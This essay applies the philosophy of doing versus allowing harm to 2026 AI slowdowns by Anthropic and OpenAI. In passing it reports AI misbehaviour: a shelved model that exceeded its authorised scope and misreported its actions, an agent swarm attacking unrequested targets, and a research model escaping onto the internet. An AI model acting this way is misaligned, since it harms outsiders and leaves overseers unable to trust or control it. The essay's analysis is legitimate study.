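# Whether pausing or regulating AI counts as doing harm or allowing it

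## What separates doing harm from allowing it

A slowdown of artificial intelligence (AI) is any measure that makes AI arrive later or less widely. Some slowdowns are voluntary restraint, in which a developer delays a model, pauses its own work or keeps a finished system from the public. Others are prohibition, in which a state uses law or force to stop people from developing or supplying AI. The usual reason for either is fear that AI could cause harm through accidents, misuse or escaping human control. But AI may also save lives, and a slowdown can prevent it from doing so in time. Suppose an AI system would have led researchers to a cure for a disease in 2030, and a slowdown delays the cure until 2032. Some people will die of the disease in those two years who would otherwise have lived.

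If people die because AI was slowed down, the slowdown's role in their deaths can be described in three ways. Whoever imposed it may have failed to help them, as a bystander fails to help a drowning stranger. Or it may have blocked somebody else who was ready to help. Or it may have taken away a protection they already had, like pulling a safety net out from under a falling man. The deaths are equally terrible under each description, but the description affects how good a reason the responsible person, company or government needs. In everyday morality, people may decline to help for reasons that would not come close to excusing an attack, such as the large sacrifice that helping would require. So if a slowdown only fails to help, a moderate risk from AI may be enough to justify it. If it is closer to killing, it needs a much stronger justification, and showing that it saves somewhat more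 people than die because of it may not be enough.

The doctrine of doing and allowing holds that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing the same harm. Someone does harm if they are its source, and allows harm if they fail to prevent it when it has another source. Fiona Woollard's *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* explains the doctrine with two mountain rescues. In the first, you are driving two badly injured men to hospital when you see a third, Charlie, trapped in the path of a rolling boulder. If you stop to free him, the two men in your car will die; if you drive on, the boulder will crush him. It seems that you may drive on. In the second, the boulder is blocking the road, and you can reach the hospital in time only by pushing it down onto Charlie, who would otherwise survive. Pushing it would again leave one man dead and two alive, but it seems that you may not do so.

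Under the doctrine, killing can still be right, as in self-defence, and allowing a death can still be monstrous, as when someone leaves a child to drown in a shallow pond. In the companion article, *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II*, Woollard argues that if we give up the doctrine, either we may kill to protect our personal projects or we must make constant sacrifices to save strangers.

### Act and omission, intention, blame

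Doing harm often means acting, and allowing harm often means not acting, but there are exceptions both ways. Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), which began the modern debate, gives the example of an actor who spoils a performance by failing to turn up. One can also allow harm by acting. In a much-used example, your accountant, through a misunderstanding, is about to sign away a tenth of your income to save the lives of people in a poor village, and you telephone to stop the payment. You have acted, but you have only refused to give the villagers your money. We therefore can't tell whether a government or a company did harm or allowed it just from the fact that the government passed a law or the company released nothing.

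Whether someone intends a harm is also separate from whether they do it or allow it. The American moral philosopher Frances Kamm describes a doctor who gives a patient morphine for pain, foreseeing that the drug will soon cause death. The doctor does not want the patient to die, but Kamm still counts this as killing because the drug causes the death, not the disease. Conversely, a man who watches a child drown because he hopes to inherit intends the death but only allows it. People who call for a pause on AI surely want nobody to die of a curable disease, but that does not show that they would merely be allowing those deaths.

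How blameworthy someone is doesn't settle whether they did harm or allowed it. Parents who let their children starve allow harm, but they are worse than most people who kill in self-defence. And if "doing" meant the more blameworthy way of being involved, the doctrine that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it would be true by definition and would tell us nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* cites experiments by Fiery Cushman and colleagues indicating that people's moral opinion of behaviour affects whether they classify it as doing or allowing. Someone who already thinks a ban on AI is wicked may therefore be quicker to call it killing.

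An uncertain harm can still be one that someone does rather than allows. If a poisoner's victim had a one-in-five chance of surviving but dies, the poisoner has still killed him. Likewise, the deaths that a slowdown would bring are uncertain, but that alone does not mean they would be merely allowed.

### Tests for telling doing from allowing

Foot's test starts from the idea that a particular death results from a particular chain of events, here called the harmful sequence. A coroner who names a cause of death picks out such a sequence. In her 1967 paper and a later essay, *Killing and Letting Die*, among others, Foot worked out several ways in which a person can stand to it:

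- *Initiating*: one starts the sequence, as by putting poison in a drink.
- *Sustaining*: one keeps it going when it would otherwise have stopped.
- *Enabling*: one removes a barrier that was holding it back, as by pulling a plug so that water runs out.
- *Forbearing to prevent*: one could step in but does not, as when one leaves a tap dripping.

A person does harm by initiating or sustaining a harmful process, and allows harm by enabling that process or choosing not to prevent it. By this test, an AI slowdown that leaves people to die of cancer looks like allowing harm, since no developer or legislator gave them cancer.

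Warren Quinn, another defender of the doctrine, raised a difficult case. A man who usually refuels his aged neighbour's furnace before it runs out rushes off one day to save some friends, and the neighbour dies of cold. The man has allowed the death, yet it is odd to say that the neighbour was already in danger before he left. Woollard replies that what matters is whether the sequence is independent of the agent, as the cold is, and not the order of events. This matters for AI because many of the people a slowdown would affect are healthy today. But Woollard concedes that Foot doesn't explain what "independent" means. The neighbour would have lived if the man had stayed, so the death does depend on him in some sense.

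Asking what would have happened if the agent had not been there is no substitute for looking at sequences, because it misclassifies cases in both directions. In an example from Shelly Kagan, a critic of the doctrine, a king's younger brother squanders his inheritance and starves when the king refuses him food. Had the king never existed, the brother would have had the throne and plenty to eat, so by this test the king did the harm, though he clearly only allowed it. In Frances Howard-Snyder's example, an assassin named Sassan shoots Victor while a second assassin stands ready to fire if Sassan hesitates. Victor would have died without Sassan, so by this test Sassan did not do the harm, though he killed Victor. Likewise, if a state does harm by banning a technology, it still does harm even if its neighbours would otherwise have secured the same ban.

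Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, distinguished harmful action from harmful inaction by the agent's most direct contribution to the harm. One contribution is more direct than another if the second explains the harm only through the first. When you drive past Charlie, your driving helps to explain his death only because it explains why you did not free him. Your most direct contribution is therefore not freeing him, so you allow his death. When you push the boulder, your most direct contribution is the push, so you do the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a complication that Quinn allowed. You are on a train and could stop it before it hits someone tied to the track, but you let it run because you want it to take you somewhere. Quinn held that you kill that person, since the train is running on your behalf. Jonathan Bennett objected that Quinn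 never explains what makes pushing an action and failing to help an inaction. Most people can sort the boulder cases without such an explanation, but a licensing rule or an expired permit is harder to classify.

Woollard (2013) gives a more exact version of Foot's idea in *If This Is My Body*. Some of the facts on which a harm depends are part of the harmful sequence, and others are only background conditions. Woollard calls the boulder's rolling down the hill a substantial fact, which can be part of the sequence, while the absence of a wall in its way is normally just a condition. An agent does harm if a chain of substantial facts runs from the agent's behaviour to the victim, and allows harm if the only connection runs through an absence.

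In one of Woollard's cases, Bob has a snakebite and must get to hospital, but his car is parked in the path of a boulder rolling towards Victor. Bob drives the car away and the boulder kills Victor. Although Bob acts, he allows the death, because his driving affects the outcome only by removing a barrier. If the boulder had been too big for any car to stop, his driving would have made no difference. In a second case, the physical events are the same but the car belongs to Victor. Woollard holds that Bob then does harm, because the absence of a barrier that belongs to the victim is part of the harmful sequence.

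"Belongs" is looser here than legal ownership. A borrowed car belongs to the borrower for the time being, and a barrier supplied by a third party counts as the victim's if the supplier meant it for the victim's use. Blair (2015), in a review of Woollard's book *Doing and Allowing Harm*, reports a further condition from the book, that the victim may have a claim to the barrier as long as the claim does not rest on need. On this view, the need people with cancer have for an unfinished model does not make it theirs.

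We also do not usually say that someone did harm if the harm came about wholly through another person's independent will. Yet we say that Elizabeth I killed Mary, Queen of Scots, though a subordinate carried out the sentence. According to Woollard, the subordinate acted because the queen ordered it, so his will was not independent enough. By the same reasoning, a state that orders a laboratory to close cannot deny doing harm just because the staff chose to obey.

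Jacob Blair doubts that the account works in every case. In the book, an absence can also count as substantial if it goes against what people normally take for granted. This is meant to explain why someone who sucks the oxygen out of a room does harm to the person inside. Blair imagines a war zone where bombs that strip the air of oxygen have become so common that the absence of oxygen surprises nobody. The account then implies that whoever sets off such a bomb merely allows people to suffocate, which cannot be right. The objection doesn't affect the boulder cases, but it is a reason for caution in applying the account to AI, because people have hardly had time to form settled expectations about it.

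Kamm's test begins with the features of letting someone die, not with the sequence of events. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, letting die always has two features that can make it easier to accept than killing: the victim loses only life he would have had with the agent's help at that time, and helping would impose on the agent. Some killings also have these features, and Kamm treats them as morally equivalent to letting die. The test can therefore be used even when people disagree about whether an act is killing or letting die. It also depends on whose help the victim would have had. If a government closes a laboratory, a patient who would have received a treatment from its work loses something the laboratory would have provided, not the government.

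### Why the difference might matter

So far, the distinction only classifies cases. It does not yet explain why it should matter whether someone caused a death or allowed it, if the person dies either way.

Foot bases the distinction on two kinds of rights, rights against interference and rights to goods or services. It typically takes more to justify interfering with someone than to justify withholding help. For example, we may not take a man's property, but we need not help him keep it. Doctors may refuse one patient the whole supply of a scarce drug when five others can each live on a fifth of it, but they may not cut up one patient to provide spare parts for five. Foot's account describes common moral opinion well but hardly explains it, because someone who doubts that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it will doubt for the same reasons that rights against interference are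 stronger.

Quinn tried to give a deeper justification for a strong right against being harmed. He argued that if others may injure or kill you whenever they stand to gain more than you stand to lose, you have no real say over what happens to your body, because your refusal counts for nothing even when the balance of gains and losses spares you. In Quinn's words, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, your body would seem "to belong to the human community". For it to be yours, your say must sometimes prevail over the greater needs of others, and a strong right against being harmed secures that.

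Howard-Snyder objects that Quinn shows people need some strong rights, but not why they need these particular ones. One could just as well give precedence to rights over the upper half of the body. Woollard tries to fill this gap with a theory of imposition. If I push a boulder onto you, my behaviour intrudes on your body, which Woollard calls causal imposition. If morality requires me to place my own body or car in front of the boulder for your sake, your need intrudes on what is mine, which is normative imposition. For something to belong to a person, that person needs protection from both. A car is not really mine if anyone may take it whenever that would be for the best, or if I must hand it over whenever someone needs it more. A rule that restricts doing harm and often permits allowing it provides both protections. Woollard concludes that without some such rule, nothing truly belongs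 to anyone, including their own body.

Woollard argues that settling for a weaker kind of belonging, one that doesn't distinguish between doing and allowing harm, would be self-defeating. If others had to prevent harm to my body as strictly as they must avoid causing it, we would have claims on each other's bodies.

I find this the strongest defence on offer

Blair calls this argument the most convincing part of Woollard's book, but it has limits. The protection can be overridden. For example, I might have to use my car to drive a dying man to hospital, even though the car is mine. The argument also concerns persons, who have bodies and belongings of their own. How much of it applies to a company is debatable, and it is harder still to apply to a state, which has no body and holds its resources for the public.

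### The case against the doctrine

The best-known attack on the distinction is James Rachels's *Active and Passive Euthanasia*. Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the boy in the bath. Jones plans to drown his own young cousin for the same reason, but the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones watches him drown, ready to push his head back under if needed. Rachels designed the cases to differ only in that Smith kills the boy and Jones lets him die, yet Jones seems no better than Smith. Rachels concludes that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral weight in itself, and that killings usually seem worse because of other things, such as the killer's motives.

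Kagan also rejects the doctrine, but he thinks this argument fails because it assumes that a factor which matters anywhere must matter everywhere in the same way. On that assumption, the opposite conclusion would follow from the mountain rescues, where the difference seems to matter a great deal. Foot replies more simply that Jones had a duty of care towards the child and no reason to neglect it, so he did wrong, and his wrong may be as bad as Smith's though it is of a different kind. Quinn adds that the doctrine is about what it takes to justify an act, which may be a separate question from how bad an unjustified act is. For example, the police need less to justify entering your home than your neighbours do, but an unjustified police break-in is, if anything, worse. These replies show that the bathtub pair does not refute the doctrine, but they do not show that the doctrine is true.

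Bennett's challenge goes further, because it concerns what the distinction is. In one of his cases, an agent pushes a vehicle down a slope towards a cliff. In the other, the vehicle is already rolling and an agent does not put a rock in front of it. Most of the ways the first agent could have moved would have left the vehicle safe, while most of the ways the second could have moved would not. Bennett takes this to be the difference between doing and allowing, and he thinks a mere count of possible movements obviously has no moral importance. He thinks people condemn killing more than letting die because killing is usually easier to avoid.

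Quinn answered Bennett with an example. If Henry keeps perfectly still, dust will settle on a tiny circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill; any movement will prevent it. On Bennett's account, Henry does harm by staying still, but he seems only to allow it, so Bennett may have analysed the wrong distinction. Woollard also disputes the claim that Bennett's distinction is obviously trivial, arguing that a duty to move in one specific way, unlike a duty to avoid one specific movement, puts a person's body at someone else's disposal.

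No analysis of the distinction removes one doubt. McMahan (1993), in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid*, asks whether how someone acts on a single occasion could really matter more than the whole of a human life. It seems to, if one may not kill one person to save two. A defender can answer, with Quinn, that people have no real say over their bodies if they lose it whenever others stand to gain more. But Woollard's version of the doctrine is not absolute, and it can settle less on its own as the number of people at stake grows, which matters for AI because both sides of that argument speak of very large numbers.

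### Why removing a barrier is the hard case

A barrier is anything that stops, or would stop, a harmful sequence of events from reaching its victim, such as a net, a medicine or a safety law. Someone who removes a barrier acts, as a killer normally does, but the harm comes from elsewhere, as it does when someone is allowed to die. AI slowdowns are often mixed in this way. When a government orders a medical AI model off the market, it acts, but disease causes the deaths that follow.

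The accounts of Foot, Quinn and Woollard part ways here, as the boulder cases show.

| What Bob does | Foot, as usually read | Quinn | Woollard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the boulder towards Victor | Doing | Doing | Doing |
| Does not drive his car into its path | Allowing | Allowing | Allowing |
| Drives his own car out of its path | Allowing | Doing | Allowing |
| Drives Victor's car out of its path | Allowing | Doing | Doing |

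The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts the answers into four families. Quinn and Bennett treat every removal of a barrier as doing harm, because the harm occurs through something the agent did. This fits the case of an enemy who pulls away the net under a man leaping from a burning building. It does not fit the case of someone who makes a telephone call to stop a payment to a poor village, or of a doctor who takes one patient off a respirator because five others will die without it. The doctor seems to be sharing out aid.

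Samuel Rickless argues the opposite, that every such removal is a case of allowing. He thinks that the enemy's malice distorts our judgement, and that if a passer-by moved the net to catch five other people, we would see it as allowing one to die. A hangman who opens a trapdoor looks like a counterexample, but Rickless replies that nothing threatened the prisoner until the trapdoor opened, so the hangman starts a harmful sequence. Guns are a problem for this family of views. In many of them, as Jonathan Schaffer has pointed out, the trigger releases a catch that holds back a spring, but nobody thinks a gunman merely allows a bullet to fly.

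Jeff McMahan and Woollard think that removing a barrier to harm sometimes counts as doing harm and sometimes as allowing it. McMahan looks at who provided the barrier, whether it needs more from that person, and whether it is already working, while Woollard looks at whose barrier it is. To answer the point about malice, Woollard uses an example in which the agent has a decent motive. A man moves a net away from under someone who has jumped, because he needs it to save his wife from another burning building. He allows the jumper to die if the net is his own, but does harm if it is the jumper's. His motive is the same in both cases, which is good evidence that malice does not explain everything. But if he pulls his own net away only to save its expensive frame from the heat, many people would call that murder. Woollard still counts it as allowing harm, and explains the reaction by saying that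 the difference between action and inaction has some moral weight of its own.

In the fourth family of views, Matthew Hanser, Timothy Hall, and Christian Barry with Gerhard Øverland place these cases in a third category, separate from both doing and allowing harm.

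## A developer delays its own model: Anthropic in November 2026

The simplest kind of slowdown is a company holding back its own work. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced two such measures. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Anthropic would also start waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

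Anthropic wanted the six weeks to improve security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. It also wanted to improve alignment, which means getting a model to act as its developers intend. Amodei said that no accident or break-in had prompted the delay. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), smaller-scale research is continuing and will make up some of the lost time, but Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. The company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities to safety and security. Customers keep the Claude models they already use.

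Amodei thinks that slowing down has drawbacks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalls starting out as a biologist looking for better treatments for diseases that had affected him and his family, and turning to AI because he thought it would speed up that search more than anything else. In September, he had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his own father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. He wrote that building AI too fast is reckless, but that not building it "deprives humanity of benefits". Depriving people of something can mean taking it from them or never giving it to them, and the tests for doing and allowing harm treat these very differently.

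OpenAI had also held back a model that September. It cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two tests, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting what it had done. Users missed out on a model that was expected to be a major improvement, especially at tasks without human help, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. But they still had GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched earlier in September.

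### Why the delay is at most allowing harm

Suppose Rosa has a fatal disease, and a model trained on the original schedule would have led researchers to a cure just in time to save her. Because Anthropic delayed the model, the cure comes a few days too late. In one sense the delay caused her death, since she would have lived without it. But in that sense every failure to prevent a death is one of its causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of houseplants that die because nobody waters them. On most modern theories of causation, the owner's neglect caused their death, although the owner only let them die. Calling the delay a cause therefore doesn't settle whether Anthropic did harm or allowed it.

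On Foot's test, the answer depends on how Anthropic is related to the harmful sequence, here the course of Rosa's disease. Anthropic did not start the disease, and it did not sustain it, since the disease would run its course without Anthropic's help. To enable it, Anthropic would have had to remove a barrier that was holding it back, and there was none, since nobody had trained the model. Anthropic therefore only forbore to prevent the death, which is allowing harm. If a planned model did count as a barrier, delaying it would be enabling, which is also allowing on Foot's test.

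Quinn's test is harder for Anthropic to pass, because Quinn counts every removal of a barrier as doing harm. Anthropic's leaders decided to delay the model and moved staff to other teams, but these acts help to explain Rosa's death only because they explain why Anthropic did not train the model in November. Its most direct contribution to her death is therefore that it did not train the model, so it allows her death, like the driver who passes Charlie. Quinn's exception for the passenger who lets the train run on does not apply, since Anthropic has no use for Rosa's disease.

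OpenAI's decision was like Bob's when he leaves his car where it is and the boulder rolls on towards Victor. Foot, Quinn and Woollard all class that as allowing harm. The decision might seem closer to removing a barrier because GPT-6.1 Astra already existed, but the model had never protected anyone outside the company.

For Woollard, the only link between Anthropic and Rosa's death is the absence of a model, and the model did not belong to Rosa, however much she needed it. Whether its absence goes against what people normally take for granted is more debatable. Anthropic released new models in September, October and November 2026, and Rojas notes that business customers rely on predictable release schedules. If people came to count on the next model as they count on the air in a room, a missed release might count as doing harm on Woollard's account. That seems a long way off, since someone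 who expects a new phone every autumn doesn't take it for granted as everyone does oxygen.

Kamm's test depends on what Rosa loses and what helping her would take from Anthropic. She loses only life she would have had with Anthropic's help. Scientists, drug companies and hospitals would also have helped save her, but Anthropic is not stopping any of them from working. Helping her would also impose on Anthropic by committing its staff and computers to a project it does not yet consider safe enough. The idea of imposition fits a company less well than a person, because Anthropic wants to train the model anyway and presumably expects to profit from it.

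The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another way Kamm compares doing with allowing. She asks what we could do to Smith, who drowned his cousin, and to Jones, who watched his cousin drown, if it would bring the child back to life. She thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. Similarly, if Anthropic had poisoned Rosa, it would seem fair to take everything the company owns to pay for an antidote. That seems much harder to justify for a company that trained a model six weeks later than planned.

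The delay may not even count as allowing her death. Allowing a death requires being able to prevent it, and nobody knows whether Anthropic could have saved anyone by starting in November.

### When it is wrong not to help

Even if Anthropic would only be allowing Rosa to die, it might still have a duty to prevent her death. The strength of a duty to help is a separate question from whether failing in that duty counts as doing harm.

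A promise can make the duty much stronger. Suppose Anthropic had signed a contract to supply a hospital with its next model by a certain date. If it then delayed the model without good reason, it would wrong the hospital and perhaps the patients. Similarly, a lifeguard who ignores a drowning swimmer does a graver wrong than a sunbather who ignores him, but the lifeguard still lets the swimmer drown. The delay differs from the case of Foot's absent actor, where breaking a commitment may turn inaction into doing, because nothing else threatened the performance, whereas Rosa already has a disease. Anthropic had not, in fact, named its next model or given a launch date.

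It would also matter if only Anthropic could help, just as the only person on a beach cannot leave a rescue to others. Even then, failing to help would not be killing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if only you can water a plant and you don't, you guarantee its death, but guaranteeing a death is not the same as doing harm. However, if Anthropic holds back, a rival may soon be able to offer much the same help. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that America's leading AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

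People who have caused someone's need have a special duty to meet it. A driver who has knocked a man down has more reason to call an ambulance than a passer-by has. If the driver leaves and the man dies, the driver has killed him by hitting him, not by failing to call an ambulance. Anthropic did not cause Rosa's cancer, so it does not have this special duty to her. But the duty could arise for harms that come from AI. Amodei expects AI to be among the best tools for defending people against AI that others have built carelessly or use maliciously. Suppose criminals used a Claude model to attack a hospital's computers, and Anthropic held back a newer model that could have stopped them. Anthropic would then have a stronger duty to help than a stranger would, because it had supplied the model used in the attack.

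That leaves the duty of easy rescue, which binds even people who have promised nothing and caused nothing. Anyone who can save a drowning man by throwing him a life preserver must do so. Delaying the model differs from refusing to throw one in two ways. Someone who throws a life preserver can see the swimmer and expect to save him. Before Anthropic's model could save Rosa, the company would have to finish training and release it, scientists would have to find a cure with it, and doctors would have to test the cure on patients. Going ahead would also have been more dangerous. Training the model in November would have added little to Anthropic's planned spending, but Amodei thought that the model's security and alignment needed more work, and much of the added danger would have fallen on people outside the company.

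### The harm that holding back may avoid

Suppose an ambulance driver receives an emergency call and notices that her brakes are failing. If she spends ten minutes repairing them and the patient dies in the meantime, she has allowed that death. If she sets off at once through crowded streets and runs somebody over, she has done harm. If the doctrine of doing and allowing is right, she needs a stronger justification for driving with bad brakes than for making the patient wait.

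Anthropic may be in a similar position. In September Amodei wrote about an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. The incident hurt no one and did little economic damage. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company that trains or releases such a system exposes other people to a risk they would not otherwise face.

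OpenAI's case is easier to judge because the company had found the fault in a model it was about to release. If GPT-6.1 Astra had gone beyond its instructions and deleted a customer's records, the harm would have come from OpenAI's own product. Amodei accepts this kind of responsibility for the whole industry, writing that AI companies should answer for harms they cause by failing to take reasonable care (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

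Under the doctrine, Anthropic's need for better alignment is a stronger reason to wait than its need for better security, if the dangers are equally large. If a badly aligned model does damage on its own, no other person's decision comes between the company and the harm, so releasing the model looks like doing harm. If thieves steal the weights and use them in an attack, the thieves do the harm, and the company's part is more like leaving a gun in an unlocked drawer. The dangers may not be equally large, however, since a stolen model could be a very dangerous weapon.

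A company still doesn't have to avoid every risk to others. Ambulances with good brakes sometimes kill people too, and we still use them. How long Anthropic should wait depends on how dangerous its next model would be, and its critics disagree with it sharply about that. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei is offering to slow down to about 85, when the only safe thing is to stop. If he is right, Anthropic has to justify continuing at all to everyone it endangers, and has little need to justify its delay to people like Rosa. Amodei rejects a complete stop, partly because he thinks AI developers can make the risks very small and partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He adds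 that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### How many deaths could the delay allow?

A six-week delay in one stage of training postpones later developments by less than six weeks, because other research continues in the meantime. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a model that estimates the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Eli Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, considers it slightly too low. According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, 170,000 people die each day from all causes, which amounts to between 340,000 and 510,000 deaths in two to three days.

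The 14-day wait could have a larger effect. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's model to calculate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) by 37 days. About 6.3 million people die in that time. But a wait has effects on this scale only if the company repeats it for one model after another, and Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment.

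Most of these people might have died with or without a slowdown. To work out how many deaths are due to the delay, one needs to know what share of deaths AI would eventually prevent. Call that share *p*, and suppose that the delay pushes every medical advance from AI back by *d* days. The number of extra deaths is then

170,000 × *p* × *d*.

This holds even if the cures arrive gradually over many years, because each arrives *d* days late. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of all deaths, a three-day delay would add 51,000 deaths. The figure reaches 510,000 only if AI would prevent every death, including those from accidents and violence. If a rival would have produced the same cures just as soon, the delay adds no deaths.

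The calculation also assumes that AI would do no great harm if it arrived sooner. If the extra time makes a catastrophe less likely, the delay saves lives as well. With about eight billion people alive, lowering the chance that AI kills everyone by one in 16,000 would save about 500,000 lives on average. This affects whether the delay is justified, but not whether Anthropic does harm or allows it, because disease would still cause the deaths that the delay fails to prevent.

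Finally, the AI Futures Project estimated how far the delay postpones dangers, but it may not postpone benefits by the same amount. A new drug could be postponed by less, because trials can take years and a two-day head start may disappear while researchers wait for patients or a regulator. Other benefits could be postponed by more, because Anthropic's researchers can continue with smaller experiments until January, while a hospital that needs the finished model may have to wait the full six weeks.

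## Stopping work already under way: OpenAI's halted training in 2026

Unlike Anthropic, which postponed a model it had not begun to train, OpenAI stopped training that was already running, and did so more than once. In August 2026 it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this later stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes and failures. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company used the time to make its research systems more secure, because its models were becoming capable of serious cyberattacks. It also kept its largest planned run on hold.

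A wider pause followed in September, after a research model got onto the internet through a gap in OpenAI's security. OpenAI first stopped the training run where this happened. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that within days it also stopped all other training and testing of its most capable models, as well as their use of tools. The pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Both pauses affected research, and customers kept access to their existing models. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to pause again as AI develops.

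If one of these pauses made Rosa's cure arrive a few days too late, it might seem to matter that OpenAI had already begun the work. A man who never goes into the water allows a drowning swimmer to die. If he swims out, takes hold of the swimmer and then lets go, it is less obvious whether he does harm or allows it.

Quinn's test depends on whether someone's most direct contribution is an action. Under this test the difference could be large, because switching off a training run looks more like an action than not starting one. OpenAI's eleven-day halt might then need a stronger justification than Anthropic's six-week delay, only because OpenAI had already started training. Quinn suspected that his account was too hard on people who withdraw their own help. He suggested that it might need "special amendments" for such cases but, as *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* points out, he never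 explained what they were.

### McMahan's account of withdrawn aid

Jeff McMahan argues that removing a barrier counts as allowing harm only if the person who removes it also provided it and the barrier either still needs that person's contributions or is not yet working. Otherwise, removing it is doing harm. His reasoning is that stopping while you are still helping someone is much like declining to help further. Once your help is complete, the person is safe without you, so undoing it puts them in danger again.

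Two of McMahan's examples show the contrast. A boy sees a dike cracking and plugs the hole with his finger. After many hours, bored and hungry, he takes his finger out, and the flood drowns the town. He has behaved badly, but he has let the townspeople die rather than killed them. A factory worker seals a cracked pipe that was leaking poison into the water supply, then comes back a year later and removes the seal. He kills the people who drink the water, even though he provided the seal himself, because it was working without any further effort from him.

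In McMahan's best-known case, a man leaps from the roof of a burning building, and a firefighter quickly sets up a net that stands by itself. While the firefighter's back is turned, the man's enemy pulls the net away. In another version, the firefighter moves the net to catch two other people who are jumping from a different building. The table lists these alongside two cases from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In one, a client phones to stop his accountant from paying a poor village. In the other, a doctor takes one patient off a respirator to save five.

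| Who removes the barrier | Provided it? | Does it still need them? | Already working? | McMahan's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The enemy moves the net | No | No | No | Doing |
| The firefighter moves the net | Yes | No | No | Allowing |
| The client stops the payment | Yes | Yes | No | Allowing |
| The doctor unplugs the respirator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowing |

When the firefighter moves his net, he only just counts as allowing harm. The net needs nothing more from him, so the sole reason is that it has not yet caught anyone.

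The doctor's case depends on what it means for a barrier to need its provider. McMahan counts a machine as still needing its provider as long as it "draws continuously on the provider's resources and exacts opportunity costs", even if, like the respirator, it doesn't have to be pumped by hand. While the respirator keeps one patient alive, the doctor can't use it for the other five. An enemy who crept into the hospital and switched it off would be doing harm, because the respirator was not his to provide.

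This broad reading has trouble with the case of a hangman who opens the trapdoor under an innocent man with a noose around his neck. The closed trapdoor was keeping the man alive. If it belongs to the hangman, keeping it shut uses the hangman's resources, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that McMahan's account may then imply that the hangman merely allows the man to die. McMahan could avoid this mistaken conclusion by adding that the danger must come from somewhere other than the person who removes the barrier. A company would be in the hangman's position if it was holding back a danger that its own product had created.

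Woollard's pair of cases, in which a man takes a net from under a jumper to save his own wife, fits McMahan's account well. The man allows harm if the net is his own, because he provided it and it has not yet caught anyone, but he does harm if it is the jumper's, because he did not provide it. McMahan's and Woollard's accounts differ on gifts. Suppose a neighbour gave the jumper the net as a present and now snatches it back as the jumper falls. The neighbour provided the net and it is not yet working, so on McMahan's wording he only allows the death, unless giving something away means that one no longer counts as its provider. For Woollard he does harm, because the net now belongs to the jumper. Woollard's answer is surely better, and it matters for AI systems that companies have sold or given away.

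### A lab interrupts its own training run

OpenAI's pauses easily meet McMahan's test for allowing harm. OpenAI provided the training, which needs computing power and staff for as long as it lasts. Monitoring also takes computing power, and OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring its models for dangerous behaviour took roughly a fifth as much as the activity being monitored. The models were unfinished, so they were not yet protecting patients like Rosa. Either the training's continuing need for resources or the models' unfinished state would be enough to make stopping a case of allowing harm.

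On McMahan's account, therefore, the runs that OpenAI interrupted count the same way as the large run it had not started. This seems right. If a lab plans to start training on Tuesday but finds a security hole on Monday and waits, it allows whatever harm comes from the delay. It would be strange if finding the same hole on Wednesday, and stopping then, meant that the lab did that harm rather than allowed it.

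McMahan makes a similar point with a rescuer who swims out to a drowning man. The man panics and threatens to pull him under, and the rescuer pushes him off. McMahan finds it absurd that trying to help could make the rescuer a killer. OpenAI, too, stopped because continuing had become dangerous. Rosa, unlike the drowning man, threatens nobody, but much of the danger from OpenAI's models fell on outsiders, who had not agreed to it. OpenAI therefore had a reason to stop that the rescuer, who risks only his own life, does not have.

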